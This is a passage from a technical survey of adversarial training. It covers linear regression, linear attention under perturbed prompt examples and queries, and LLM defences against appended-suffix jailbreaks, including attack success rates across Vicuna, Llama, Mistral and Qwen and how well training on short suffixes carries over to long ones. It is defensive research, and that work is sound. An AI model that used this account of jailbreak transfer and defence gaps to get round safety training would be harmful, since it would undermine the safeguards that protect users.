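$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-\eta\big[A(m-\|w_0\|_2^2)+Bm\big],\qquad \frac{d\rho^2}{dt}=-2\eta\big[A(\rho^2-m)+B\rho^2\big]+\eta^2R_\varepsilon(w).$$

The last term comes from the noise of single-example steps. For a general covariance matrix, Sabelli's system has one set of equations for each eigenvector, and these sets are coupled.

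The noise term keeps the error above its minimum. For $\|w_0\|_2=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the lowest possible robust error is 0.79. The error predicted by the equations settles at 0.83 for $\eta=0.1$ and at 1.05 for $\eta=0.5$. With a larger learning rate, the error gets close to its final value sooner, but that value is higher. As $\eta$ goes to zero, the limit becomes the ridge solution of Xing and colleagues.

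In ordinary least squares without target noise, the noise in the training steps disappears as the model approaches $w_0$, so a constant learning rate can bring the weights steadily closer. Under attack, the loss stays positive even at the best weights, and the steps remain noisy there. Sabelli proves that in this case no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards those weights.

In simulations of noiseless least squares and of logistic regression on two Gaussian classes, the robust error clustered more tightly around the predicted curve as $d$ increased. The theory covers training only until Danskin's condition first fails, so it doesn't apply when the weights start at zero, where every perturbation is equally harmful.

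## Linear attention trained against perturbed examples in the prompt

An ordinary linear model learns one regression problem from its training set. A transformer can also solve regression problems that appear only in its prompt. Given a prompt of labelled examples and a query, it predicts the query's label without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it gives an adversary a new target, the examples in the prompt. Since 2025, theorists have studied adversarial training against such attacks in linear attention, where the trained weights still have an exact formula.

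### Regression inside a prompt

Each prompt poses a new problem. The task weights $w$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution in $d$ dimensions. The $N$ inputs $x_i$ and the query $x_q$ are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and the labels are $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, without noise. The model receives all of this as a matrix with one column per example, in which a zero takes the place of the query's unknown label:

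$$E=\begin{pmatrix}x_1&\cdots&x_N&x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_N&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attention layer multiplies the columns by a matrix $W^V$ and adds a weighted sum of the results to each column. The weights come from scores that compare pairs of columns through a second matrix, $W^{KQ}$. In an ordinary transformer, a softmax makes these weights positive and makes them add up to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and only divides the scores by $N$:

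$$f(E)=E+W^V E\cdot\frac{E^\top W^{KQ}E}{N}.$$

The prediction $\hat y$ is the bottom-right entry of the output, where the zero was. Many entries of the two matrices do not affect it, and some others stay at zero throughout training if they start there. The prediction then simplifies to

$$\hat y=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,x_i^\top A\,x_q,$$

where the $d\times d$ matrix $A$ is the top-left block of $W^{KQ}$ multiplied by the bottom-right entry of $W^V$.

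This formula gives the prediction after one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. For the squared loss $\frac1{2N}\sum_i(y_i-u\cdot x_i)^2$, the negative gradient at $u=0$ is $\frac1N\sum_iy_ix_i$. Multiplying it by $A^\top$ gives a weight vector, and the model's prediction is the dot product of that vector with $x_q$. The matrix $A$ is called a preconditioner because it rescales the step differently in different directions.

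After training on unlimited prompts without an attack, the preconditioner is

$$A=\Big[\big(1+\tfrac1N\big)\Lambda+\tfrac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I\Big]^{-1},$$

where the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$ is the mean squared length of an input. In a long prompt, $A$ is close to $\Lambda^{-1}$ and the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to $\Lambda w$, so the single step ends near the true weights $w$. In a short prompt the average is noisy, and the extra terms in $A$ make the step shorter.

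*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) proved that an attacker can make a linear-attention model output any number by replacing a single example in the prompt.

### Perturbing a limited number of examples by a limited amount

That attacker can use arbitrarily large numbers, but someone who adds text to a language model's prompt must choose each token (a word or piece of a word) from a finite vocabulary. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the size of each change. The prompt contains $N$ clean examples followed by $M$ further examples with correct labels, and the adversary adds a perturbation $\delta_j$ with $\|\delta_j\|_2\le\varepsilon$ to each of these $M$ inputs. It cannot change the labels, the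 first $N$ examples or the query.

The robust generalisation error is

$$R_\varepsilon(A,M)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le\varepsilon}\ \tfrac12(\hat y-y_q)^2\Big],$$

where $y_q=w\cdot x_q$ is the correct answer and $\hat y$ now averages over all $N+M$ examples. The expectation is over new tasks and new prompts. The model trains against $M_{\text{train}}$ perturbed examples and later faces $M_{\text{test}}$ of them.

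Fu and colleagues minimise this error indirectly, through a closed-form upper bound on the training loss called the surrogate loss. Linear attention multiplies the prompt matrix by itself, so the perturbations enter the full model's prediction both linearly and in products with each other. To derive the bound, Fu and colleagues split the prediction error into four parts: the error on the unperturbed prompt, two parts that are linear in the perturbations and one that is quadratic. The square of a sum of four numbers is at most four times the sum of their squares, so they can bound each part separately.

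They then analyse training by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the weights start small enough and in a suitable form, the preconditioner converges to

$$A=K(M_{\text{train}})^{-1}\Lambda,\qquad K(M)=\Gamma(M)\Lambda+\varepsilon^2\psi(M)\,I,$$

$$\Gamma(M)=\frac{N+M+1}{N+M}\Lambda+\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{N+M}I,\qquad \psi(M)=\frac{M^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)}{(N+M)^2}.$$

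When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the solution without an attack for a prompt of $N+M$ examples. The attack adds $\varepsilon^2\psi$, which shrinks the weights much as the ridge regression penalty does.

The shrinkage is strongest where the inputs vary least. For a long prompt, the preconditioner is approximately $s/(s^2+\varepsilon^2\psi)$ along a direction in which the inputs have variance $s$. Without an attack this equals $1/s$, so the model amplifies directions of low variance to recover the true weights. Under a strong attack it is close to $s/(\varepsilon^2\psi)$, so the model suppresses those directions. As in ordinary regression, large weights in directions of low variance improve accuracy only slightly but make the model more vulnerable to attack.

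### Where the square root comes from

For the trained model, Fu and colleagues prove the bound

$$R_\varepsilon(A,M_{\text{test}})\ \le\ 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\big[\Lambda^3K(M_{\text{test}})K(M_{\text{train}})^{-2}\big]+2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda).$$

To simplify it, they assume that the largest eigenvalue of $\Lambda$ is bounded, that neither $M_{\text{train}}$ nor $M_{\text{test}}$ exceeds a multiple of $N$, and that $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt d$. The bound then has the order

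$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}.$$

The last term is $N^2$ times the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so it stays the same if $M_{\text{test}}$ quadruples and $M_{\text{train}}$ doubles. This scaling is the basis of the paper's main claim that training on short attacks of length $\sqrt M$ is enough to defend against attacks of length $M$.

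The two lengths have different powers because $M_{\text{test}}$ scales the adversary's effect directly, while $M_{\text{train}}$ reduces it by shrinking $A$. When $M$ is small compared with $N$, the adversary can change the prediction by an amount proportional to $M_{\text{test}}$ and to the size of $A$. During training, the surrogate loss penalises the square of this change, so its penalty on $A$ grows like $M_{\text{train}}^2$. When that penalty dominates, $A$ shrinks like $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$. The change at test time is then proportional to $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and squaring it gives the last term of the bound.

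A radius of order $\sqrt d$ is large. If $\Lambda=I$, a typical input also has length $\sqrt d$, so the adversary can move an example about as far as its own length. Replacing a token is a change of roughly the same relative size. If tokens are one-hot vectors, replacing one with another moves the input by $\sqrt2$, or 1.4 times its length.

### A numerical case

Let $\Lambda=I$, $d=20$, $N=100$, $M_{\text{train}}=20$ and $\varepsilon^2=20$. The preconditioner is then a multiple $c$ of the identity matrix, and the surrogate loss is

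$$2d\,(Kc^2-2c+1),\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\quad c=\frac1K.$$

Without an attack, $K=\Gamma=141/120=1.175$ and $c=0.851$. With the attack, $\psi=400\times20/120^2=0.556$, so $K=1.175+20\times0.556=12.29$ and $c$ falls to 0.081. Given the same prompt, the adversarially trained model therefore makes predictions less than a tenth as large as those of the model trained without an attack.

A model that shrinks its predictions this much should be compared with one that always predicts zero. Fu and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from their definitions. An adversary cannot change a prediction that is always zero, so the robust error equals the standard error, $\frac12\mathbb E[(w\cdot x_q)^2]=\frac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is 10 in the example. The first term of the bound for the trained model is never negative, so the bound is at least $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$,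 or 40 in the example. At $M_{\text{test}}=20$ the bound is 43. The bound therefore cannot show that the trained model is better than predicting zero, whatever the values of $N$, $M$, $\varepsilon$ and $\Lambda$.

The proof is loose, which is part of the problem. It uses a factor of four to bound a sum of four parts, and this makes the bound's minimum four times the error from predicting zero. Only two of the four parts remain at the trained weights, so a factor of two would be enough. The minimum would then be $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, which is still twice the error from predicting zero. The bound also omits a negative term from the surrogate loss, and restoring it lowers the bound from 43 to 37.

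The exact robust error does not need the bound at all. At the trained weights, the quadratic part has vanished and the prediction is linear in the perturbations. The argument for ordinary linear regression then gives the worst case exactly:

$$\max_{\|\delta_j\|_2\le\varepsilon}|\hat y-y_q|=|\hat y_0-y_q|+\frac{\varepsilon\,\|Ax_q\|_2}{N+M}\sum_{j=1}^M|y_j|,$$

where $\hat y_0$ is the prediction from the unperturbed prompt and the sum runs over the labels of the $M$ exposed examples. This formula, which is also not in the paper, gives the following approximate errors for $M_{\text{test}}=20$.

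| Model | Coefficient $c$ | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without an attack | 0.851 | 1.49 | 68 |
| Trained on the surrogate loss | 0.081 | 8.45 | 12 |
| Always predicts zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Adversarial training removes most of the damage, but the trained model still does worse under attack than a model that ignores its prompt. It also loses most of its accuracy on unperturbed prompts.

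The square-root rule describes how the exact error behaves. With $M_{\text{test}}=100$, the model trained with $M_{\text{train}}=20$ has a robust error of about 22. Keeping $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ at its earlier value requires $M_{\text{train}}=45$, which gives about 13. Training on all 100 perturbed examples gives about 11. A short attack in training therefore achieves most of the reduction in error that a long one would. However, as $M_{\text{train}}$ grows, the error approaches 10 from above because the coefficient approaches zero.

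Minimising the exact robust error instead of the surrogate loss would not help here. For $M=20$ and any radius above about 2.1 (less than half the length of a typical input), the best $A$ in this family of models is zero. The robust error is convex in $A$ and does not change when all the data are rotated, so the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity, $cI$. Increasing $c$ from zero initially reduces the ordinary error at a rate of 20 but adds damage from the attack at a rate of $9.6\,\varepsilon$, which is larger once $\varepsilon>2.1$. A negative $c$ increases both the ordinary error and the damage. Xing and colleagues found a similar cut-off in ordinary regression without noise, where the robust weights are zero above a certain radius.

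With $\varepsilon=\sqrt d$, predicting zero becomes the best option once the adversary controls more than about $1.6/d$ of the examples, or 8% for $d=20$. This radius simplifies the bound, but it is so large that a single layer of linear attention often has no useful robust solution. The layer averages over all the examples, as one gradient step does, so it can limit the influence of a bad example only by limiting the influence of every example.

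### Transformers with more layers

Anwar and colleagues trained eight-layer GPT-2-type transformers with softmax attention on regression prompts with 20 input dimensions and 40 examples. Ordinary training left these models vulnerable to altered examples, even though their greater depth might have let them detect and discount such examples. An attacker could bring the prediction close to a chosen target by altering one input, but generally had to alter the labels of several examples to do the same.

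Adversarial training against three altered examples made models significantly more robust to seven, particularly when the attack changed the inputs. This agrees with the idea that training on short attacks protects against longer ones. Training against altered inputs reduced accuracy on clean prompts very little, while training against altered labels reduced it somewhat more. Single-layer linear attention with a large perturbation radius cannot avoid losing accuracy on clean prompts, so the deeper models probably do something other than shrink their predictions.

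Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks computed for linear attention work on these transformers. The attacks disrupted the predictions but did not produce the outputs the attacker had chosen. This is evidence against the view that larger transformers solve regression prompts with a single gradient step, and it weakens the case for using linear attention to predict how larger transformers behave under attack.

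Longer prompts made the transformers more robust when the number of altered examples was fixed, but made almost no difference when the proportion was fixed. This finding does match the formula for linear attention, in which the exact worst case depends on $M/(N+M)$, the share of the examples that the adversary controls.

### Training language models on appended text

Fu and colleagues tested the square-root rule on language models. The attacks append text to a harmful request to make the model comply. Adversarial training finds such text for the current model and trains the model to refuse the request anyway. A second term in the training loss rewards good answers to ordinary instructions, to keep the model useful.

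They trained five open models with seven or eight billion parameters: Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The appended text had 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens in training and eight different lengths from 5 to 120 tokens in testing. This gave 48 combinations of lengths for each model and each method of generating the text. For each combination, they measured the attack's success rate on 100 harmful requests, with another language model as judge, and calculated how this rate correlated with $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$.

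For the method used in training, the correlation was above 0.7 in all five models, including 0.76 for Llama-3-8B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-7B. Four other methods gave much less consistent results. On Qwen2.5-7B, two of them gave clear correlations of 0.58 and 0.72, while the other two gave 0.16 and −0.24, neither statistically significant. On Llama-3-8B, none of the four gave a significant correlation.

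Fu and colleagues say the correlation is missing for two of the four methods because training reduced the attacks' success rate to nearly zero in most cases, leaving little variation to correlate with anything. For the other two, they suggest that training on one kind of attack may not carry over fully to unfamiliar ones.

Even the strong correlations only weakly support the square root. If attacks succeed more often when the appended text is longer, and less often when training used longer text, then the success rate will tend to correlate with any quantity that rises with $M_{\text{test}}$ and falls with $M_{\text{train}}$, such as the ratio $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ without the square root. An experiment would have to show that the square root fits better than such alternatives to confirm the theory's exponent.

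Training with 20 appended tokens reduced the attack success rate by at least 30% in all the experiments, including those with 120 tokens at test time, and this finding does not depend on the exponent. For Vicuna-7B, training took 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50. Training with more tokens brought no consistent benefit against one attack that does not rely on appended text. That attack's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training with 5 tokens, and was 55% after training with 50.

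The trained language models lost some quality on ordinary instructions but remained useful. In an automated comparison, their answers beat those of an older reference model close to half of the time or more. The theory and the experiments agree on the direction in which the two lengths matter, but the mechanisms may well differ. The linear model becomes robust by relying less on the whole prompt, whereas a language model can learn to recognise and refuse harmful requests while still answering other prompts.

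### Perturbing embeddings instead of text

Searching for harmful text is slow because tokens are discrete. A faster method, continuous adversarial training, perturbs the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Since embeddings can change by any small amount, projected gradient descent works on them directly. But a perturbed embedding usually corresponds to no real token, so it is not obvious why this training protects against text attacks.

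Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied this question by adding an embedding matrix $W$ to the linear attention model, so that the attention layer receives $Wx_i$ instead of $x_i$. During training, the adversary perturbs the embeddings of all $N$ examples, each by at most $\varepsilon$. During testing, it perturbs the last $M$ inputs, each by at most $\rho$, before $W$ is applied.

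As in the 2025 paper, the analysis replaces the minimax loss with a closed-form upper bound. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_d$ be the singular values of the trained matrix $W$, the factors by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest. If the embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs, the robust error is at most of order

$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\ +\ 1.$$

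The first term falls as the training radius $\varepsilon$ grows. Fu and Wang use this to explain why perturbing embeddings protects against attacks on the input. However, the second term and the error of a model that always predicts zero both stay constant. This bound also does not show that the trained model is better than one that ignores its prompt.

A simple case shows what happens to the model. Suppose that $\Lambda=I$ and $W=\sigma I$, so that the embedding only rescales the inputs. The formula that Fu and Wang derive for the trained model then reduces to linear attention with the coefficient

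$$c=\frac{1}{1+\frac{d+1}{N}+\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{\sigma^2}}.$$

Training on perturbed embeddings therefore also works by shrinking the predictions, and the amount of shrinkage depends on the ratio of $\varepsilon$ to $\sigma$. With $d=20$, $N=100$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the coefficient is 0.047 for $\sigma=1$ and 0.71 for $\sigma=10$.

The second value points to a weakness of the method. If the size of the embedding matrix is not limited, the model can make a perturbation of fixed size negligible by enlarging its embeddings. In this simple case the surrogate loss keeps falling as $\sigma$ increases, so it has no minimum at any finite embedding matrix. But larger embeddings also magnify an attack on the inputs, so the model becomes as vulnerable to it as if it had been trained without attacks. The theorem gives the best attention weights for a given $W$ but does not determine which $W$ training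 will find.

### A penalty on the spread of singular values

Fu and Wang conclude from their bound that the singular values should be neither too large nor too small. They add the penalty $\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2$ to the training loss, where $\bar\sigma$ is the mean singular value and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The bound only partly justifies this penalty. Reducing a large singular value always lowers the bound, but raising the smallest one increases both the numerator and the denominator, and lowers the bound only if the fourth powers of the other singular values sum to more than $\varepsilon^4$. The penalty also measures only how much the singular values differ, so it is zero whenever they are all equal, however large, and does not stop the embeddings from all growing at once.

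The penalty was tested on six language models with a perturbation radius of 0.05. Usefulness is the percentage of comparisons in which the model's answers beat those of a reference model. The attack success rates below are averages over the six attacks in the paper.

| Model | Win rate without penalty | Win rate with penalty | Attack success without penalty | Attack success with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
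| Vicuna-7B | 36.7% | 65.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.8% | 29.1% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 67.5% | 65.8% | 12.4% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.7% | 29.7% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.1% | 74.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% | 40.4% | 6.1% | 6.3% |

Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B became much more useful but slightly easier to attack. Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B became harder to attack and lost a little usefulness. Fu and Wang can fairly call this a better balance between usefulness and robustness for these four models. Both averages got worse for the other two models. The change was small for Gemma-2B, but Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 percentage points of usefulness.

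Training with and without the penalty also differed in the weight on the adversarial part of the loss, which was 0.1 with the penalty and 0.5 without it. The lower weight could by itself explain why Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B became more useful and less robust, but not why Llama-2-7B became more robust to all six attacks.

Varying $\beta$ could have shown whether the penalty was responsible, but values from 0.2 to 1.0 produced no clear trend. For Vicuna-7B, the win rate ranged from 57% to 70% and was highest at $\beta=0.6$. Fu and Wang suggest that their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients in a way that partly cancels changes in a loss term's weight. This would also make the penalty's effect hard to control. A run with the adversarial weight at 0.1 and no penalty would separate the two changes, but the smallest $\beta$ they compare is 0.2.

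## Linear attention trained against perturbed queries

An adversary can also perturb only the query and leave the examples in the prompt unchanged, much as it perturbs a test input in ordinary adversarial training. A model trained against such attacks on many classification tasks might also be robust on a task it has never seen, given only a prompt of clean examples. If so, a developer could do the adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation, once, and users could adapt the model to new tasks without repeating it.

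The work described here uses linear attention with a mask that keeps the query out of the sums over examples. With this mask, the model's score for a query $z$ is $w\cdot z$ at any depth, where the weights $w$ depend on the prompt but not on the query. The closed form for linear classifiers therefore gives the worst perturbation of the query exactly. Adversarial pretraining trains the model to turn a prompt into a robust linear classifier.

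### One layer and features of unequal strength

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2025), in *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners*, studied a single linear-attention layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks on the query. In task $c$ of the $d$ pretraining tasks, feature $c$ equals the label, and every other feature is uniform between 0 and $\lambda$ times the label, with $\lambda<1$. Feature $c$ is robust because no attack of size $\varepsilon<1$ can reverse it. Each of the other features is weak, and an attack of size $\lambda/2$ cancels its average signal. Training minimises the linear loss $-y(w\cdot z)$ under attack, and every entry of the attention matrices must lie between 0 and 1.

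The global minimiser without an attack consists of ones wherever an entry affects the prediction. Multiplying out the layer gives

$$w=\Big[\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i+s_i)^2\Big]\,(1,1,\dots,1),$$

where $s_i$ is the sum of the entries of $x_i$. The prompt affects only the length of $w$, so the predicted label is the sign of the sum of the query's entries in every task. This rule is accurate on clean data because all features agree with the label. It also explains a further result in the paper, that adding adversarial examples to this model's prompt does not make it robust.

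At the radius where this rule's average robust margin falls to zero, $\varepsilon=(1+(d-1)\lambda/2)/d$, the minimiser has an identity matrix in place of a block of ones, and the weights become

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(y_i+s_i)\,x_i.$$

Each feature now has a weight roughly proportional to its average strength in the prompt. With $d=20$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the robust feature gets about 20 times the weight of each of the other features. If we scale the robust feature's weight to 1, the average robust margin at $\varepsilon=0.0975$ is 0.86, compared with zero for the standard rule. When Kumano and colleagues trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, it reached the predicted matrices.

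Above a certain radius, all relevant entries are zero and the model gives every query a score of zero. With $\lambda=0.1$, this radius is 0.94 for $d=20$ and only 0.08 for $d=10{,}000$. A simple nonlinear rule, which predicts the sign of the query's largest entry, is correct in all these tasks for any radius below 1/2. Kumano and colleagues conclude that no universally robust one-layer model exists when weak features vastly outnumber the single robust feature.

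That conclusion depends on the ban on negative entries. In a long prompt, all the weak features have the same weight in every task. If the off-diagonal entries of the second matrix could be slightly negative, the layer could subtract that shared weight from every weight, leaving only the robust feature. The model would then be correct in every pretraining task for any radius below 1.

### Average margins on new tasks

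The test tasks are more varied. They have $d_{\text{rob}}$ robust features with means of order $\alpha$, $d_{\text{vul}}$ weak ones with means of order $\beta$, and possibly irrelevant features with mean zero. Kumano and colleagues bound the expected robust margin, averaged over prompts and queries. Without irrelevant features, the sign of the bound depends on

$$d_{\text{rob}}\,\alpha+d_{\text{vul}}\,\beta-(d_{\text{rob}}+d_{\text{vul}})\,\varepsilon$$

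for the standard model and on

$$d_{\text{rob}}\,\alpha^2+d_{\text{vul}}\,\beta^2-(d_{\text{rob}}\,\alpha+d_{\text{vul}}\,\beta)\,\varepsilon$$

for the adversarially pretrained one, up to constant factors. The squares appear because the second model weights each feature by its strength. The first expression is part of an upper bound, and the second is part of a lower bound that also requires most features not to be negatively correlated with the rest.

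For $\alpha=160/255$, $\beta=8/255$ and a radius of order $\beta$, the paper estimates that the standard model becomes vulnerable at roughly 20 weak features per robust one, while the adversarially pretrained model tolerates up to roughly 400. With the constants set to 1 and $\varepsilon=2\beta$, the expressions change sign at 18 and 360 weak features per robust one, respectively. At $\varepsilon=\beta$, both stay positive for any number of weak features, so the thresholds depend heavily on the constants.

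The standard model gives every feature the same weight, so irrelevant features make it more vulnerable without improving its accuracy. In the adversarially pretrained model with a long prompt, the weight of an irrelevant feature equals its variance, so irrelevant features with low variance do little harm.

A positive expected margin does not guarantee a low error rate. If the robust margin is 10 for a tenth of queries and −1 for the rest, its average is 0.1 but the error rate is 90%. Reversing the signs gives an average of −0.1 and an error rate of only 10%, so the upper bound on the standard model's expected margin does not prove that the model fails often. Even when the margin is Gaussian, a positive average ensures only that the error rate is below 50%.

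Kumano and colleagues also measured accuracy directly, using the matrices from their theory without training on images. Each test involved telling apart two classes from a standard image dataset, and they averaged the results over all 45 pairs of classes.

| Dataset | Standard: clean accuracy | Standard: robust accuracy | Adversarial: clean accuracy | Adversarial: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
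| MNIST | 94% | 4% | 93% | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91% | 20% | 89% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 68% | 21% | 64% | 34% |

On CIFAR-10, the improved model is still less accurate under attack than a classifier that always gives the same answer, which is right half the time under any attack. The researchers also used each task's training data to flip the sign of every feature that correlated negatively with the label, so some of the adaptation to a new task took place outside the model.

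The same preprocessing affects their finding that the adversarially pretrained model needs more examples than the standard model to be accurate on clean queries. The standard model's predicted label does not depend on the prompt, so the model needs no examples once the features have the right signs. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning can undo the robustness. Retraining the second attention matrix on clean queries from one of the pretraining tasks turns the robust model back into the standard one, but retraining the first leaves it robust.

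### Gaussian tasks that differ by a rotation

In a second paper, from October 2026, Kumano proved results about the robust error rate itself, for any number of layers and $\ell_2$ attacks. An input with label $y$ is

$$x=y\,U a,\qquad a\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma),$$

where $U$ is an orthogonal matrix, drawn uniformly at random for each task. A new task is thus the same pair of Gaussian classes in a new orientation. The adversary may move the query by a distance $b<\|\mu\|_2$, which the paper writes as $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

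The robust Bayes classifier for a task has weights $U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, with the same $\tau$ as for a single pair of Gaussian classes. All tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, so pretraining can store the necessary information about them in the attention matrices, but the model has to infer $U$ from the prompt.

### How layers build the robust direction

In a long prompt, the average of $y_ix_i$ is $U\mu$ and the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ is $USU^\top$, where $S=\Sigma+\mu\mu^\top$. Consider layers that change only the bottom row of the prompt matrix, which holds the labels. The first layer adds $\xi\,(U\mu)\cdot z$ to the query's empty label entry, where $\xi$ is a trained number. It also adds $\xi\,(U\mu)\cdot x_i$ to the label entry of every example. The second layer multiplies these new entries by the inputs and averages the products, which brings in $S\mu$. If the weights after $\ell$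 layers are $Uv_\ell$, then

$$v_{\ell+1}=v_\ell+\xi\,(\mu+S v_\ell),\qquad v_0=0,$$

so $v_1=\xi\mu$ and $v_2=2\xi\mu+\xi^2S\mu$. With a negative $\xi$ and the sign of the output reversed, each layer performs one step of gradient descent on the squared loss of the prompt's examples. Since $Sv$ equals $\Sigma v$ plus a multiple of $\mu$, the weights after $L$ layers are a combination of $\mu,\Sigma\mu,\dots,\Sigma^{L-1}\mu$.

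Let $r$ be the number of distinct eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ in whose eigenspaces $\mu$ has a nonzero component. The robust direction multiplies the component for eigenvalue $s$ by $1/(s+\tau)$, while a linear combination of $\mu,\dots,\Sigma^{r-1}\mu$ multiplies it by a polynomial $p(s)$ of degree at most $r-1$. Such a polynomial can take any prescribed values at the $r$ eigenvalues, so some combination equals the robust direction. A polynomial of lower degree cannot match these values, because $(s+\tau)p(s)-1$ would then have degree at most $r-1$ but $r$ roots, so it would be zero everywhere, although it equals $-1$ at $s=-\tau$.

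The single number $\xi$ cannot set all the coefficients separately, so Kumano's proof also lets the layers rescale the inputs. Each of the first $r-1$ layers sets the weight for one eigenvalue of $S$ and then removes that component from the inputs, so later layers do not act on it. The last layer sets the remaining weight and the overall scale. A model with $L\ge r$ layers can therefore reach the robust Bayes error as the prompt grows, using the same attention matrices for every orientation.

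This depth is sufficient but not necessary. Layers that rescale the inputs produce higher powers of $\Sigma$ in fewer layers, and two of them can reach $\Sigma^3\mu$. A shallower model may therefore approximate the robust direction well, even if it cannot match it exactly.

### A case with two eigenvalues

Let $\mu=(1,3)$ and $\Sigma=\mathrm{diag}(0.1,10)$, so the second feature has a larger mean but far more noise. We take $\tau=1$, which corresponds to an attack of radius 0.95. With a long prompt, a one-layer model that treats all orientations alike can only use a multiple of $\mu$, whether or not pretraining includes attacks. A two-layer model can also use $\Sigma\mu$, and the robust direction is $0.917\,\mu-0.083\,\Sigma\mu$. The errors below follow from the formula for Gaussian classes.

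| Model | Weights before rotation | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | (1, 3) | 14.6% | 23.0% |
| Two layers, standard pretraining | (10, 0.3) | 0.05% | 33.5% |
| Two layers, adversarial pretraining | (0.91, 0.27) | 2.9% | 18.2% |

The one-layer model accounts for the means but not the variances, so it relies too much on the noisy feature. The adversarially pretrained two-layer model reduces both errors. The two-layer model with standard pretraining relies too little on the noisy feature and almost entirely on the first feature, which the attack can nearly cancel.

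### What pretraining on many tasks achieves

A model that can represent the robust classifier will not necessarily learn it. Kumano considers the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss over $T$ pretraining tasks, each with $N$ examples and one query. The loss must be smooth, convex and decreasing, like the logistic loss. If $L\ge r$ and the attention matrices have bounded size, then with high probability the excess robust error on any task in the family is at most of order

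$$\frac1{\sqrt T}+\frac1N.$$

The first term comes from estimating an average loss from $T$ tasks. The second comes from estimating the orientation from $N$ examples. It falls as $1/N$ because the robust error is flat near its minimum, as it is for a single pair of Gaussian classes.

The minimiser has the right direction because the inputs are Gaussian. Setting the gradient of the expected worst-case loss to zero and integrating by parts gives

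$$\Big(k\,\Sigma+\frac{b}{\|w\|_2}I\Big)w=\mu$$

for some positive number $k$ that depends on the loss. Dividing by $k$ shows that $w$ is a multiple of $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$. The choice of loss affects only its length.

Setting $b=0$ in the same equation gives the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$. Standard pretraining therefore has a constant excess robust error when $r\ge2$ and the attack has positive radius, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Under the same conditions, adversarial pretraining has a constant excess standard error. In the two-eigenvalue case, the excess robust error is 15 percentage points and the excess standard error is nearly 3. When $r=1$, the two directions coincide and there is no trade-off.

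In this Gaussian setting, ordinary training would also find the robust direction if independent noise of variance $\tau$ were added to each entry of the training queries, although Kumano suggests that adversarial training is necessary to make such models robust. This requires knowing $\tau$, and in high dimension the noise vector has to be much longer than the attack vector.

The constants in the bound depend on the dimension, the depth and the allowed size of the matrices, so the bound does not determine how many tasks are enough in practice. It also assumes that training finds a global minimiser, although the loss of a multilayer model is not convex in its matrices. Kumano proves that gradient flow succeeds in one special case, with two layers, $r\le2$ and only the last matrix trained. The weights $w$ are then a linear function of that matrix plus a constant, which makes the problem convex.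 If the matrix stays bounded during training, the excess error after training time $t$ is at most of order $1/t+1/\sqrt T+1/N$.

The unseen tasks share $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ with the pretraining tasks and differ only in orientation, so they are less new than the term suggests. The paper is also a recent preprint that other researchers have had little time to examine. Kumano reports that AI tools helped formulate the mathematical claims and provided critical ingredients of the proofs, and that he checked every proof independently.

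### How many examples the prompt needs

Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning can need about $\sqrt d$ examples where ordinary learning needs one. Kumano proves a similar gap for the number of examples in the prompt. The result assumes that $\|\mu\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt d$ and that the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ and the difference $\|\mu\|_2-b$ stay between positive constants, so the attack can cancel almost all of the mean. For any fixed excess error below one half and large enough $d$, one example is then enough for standard prediction, but robust prediction needs on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples.

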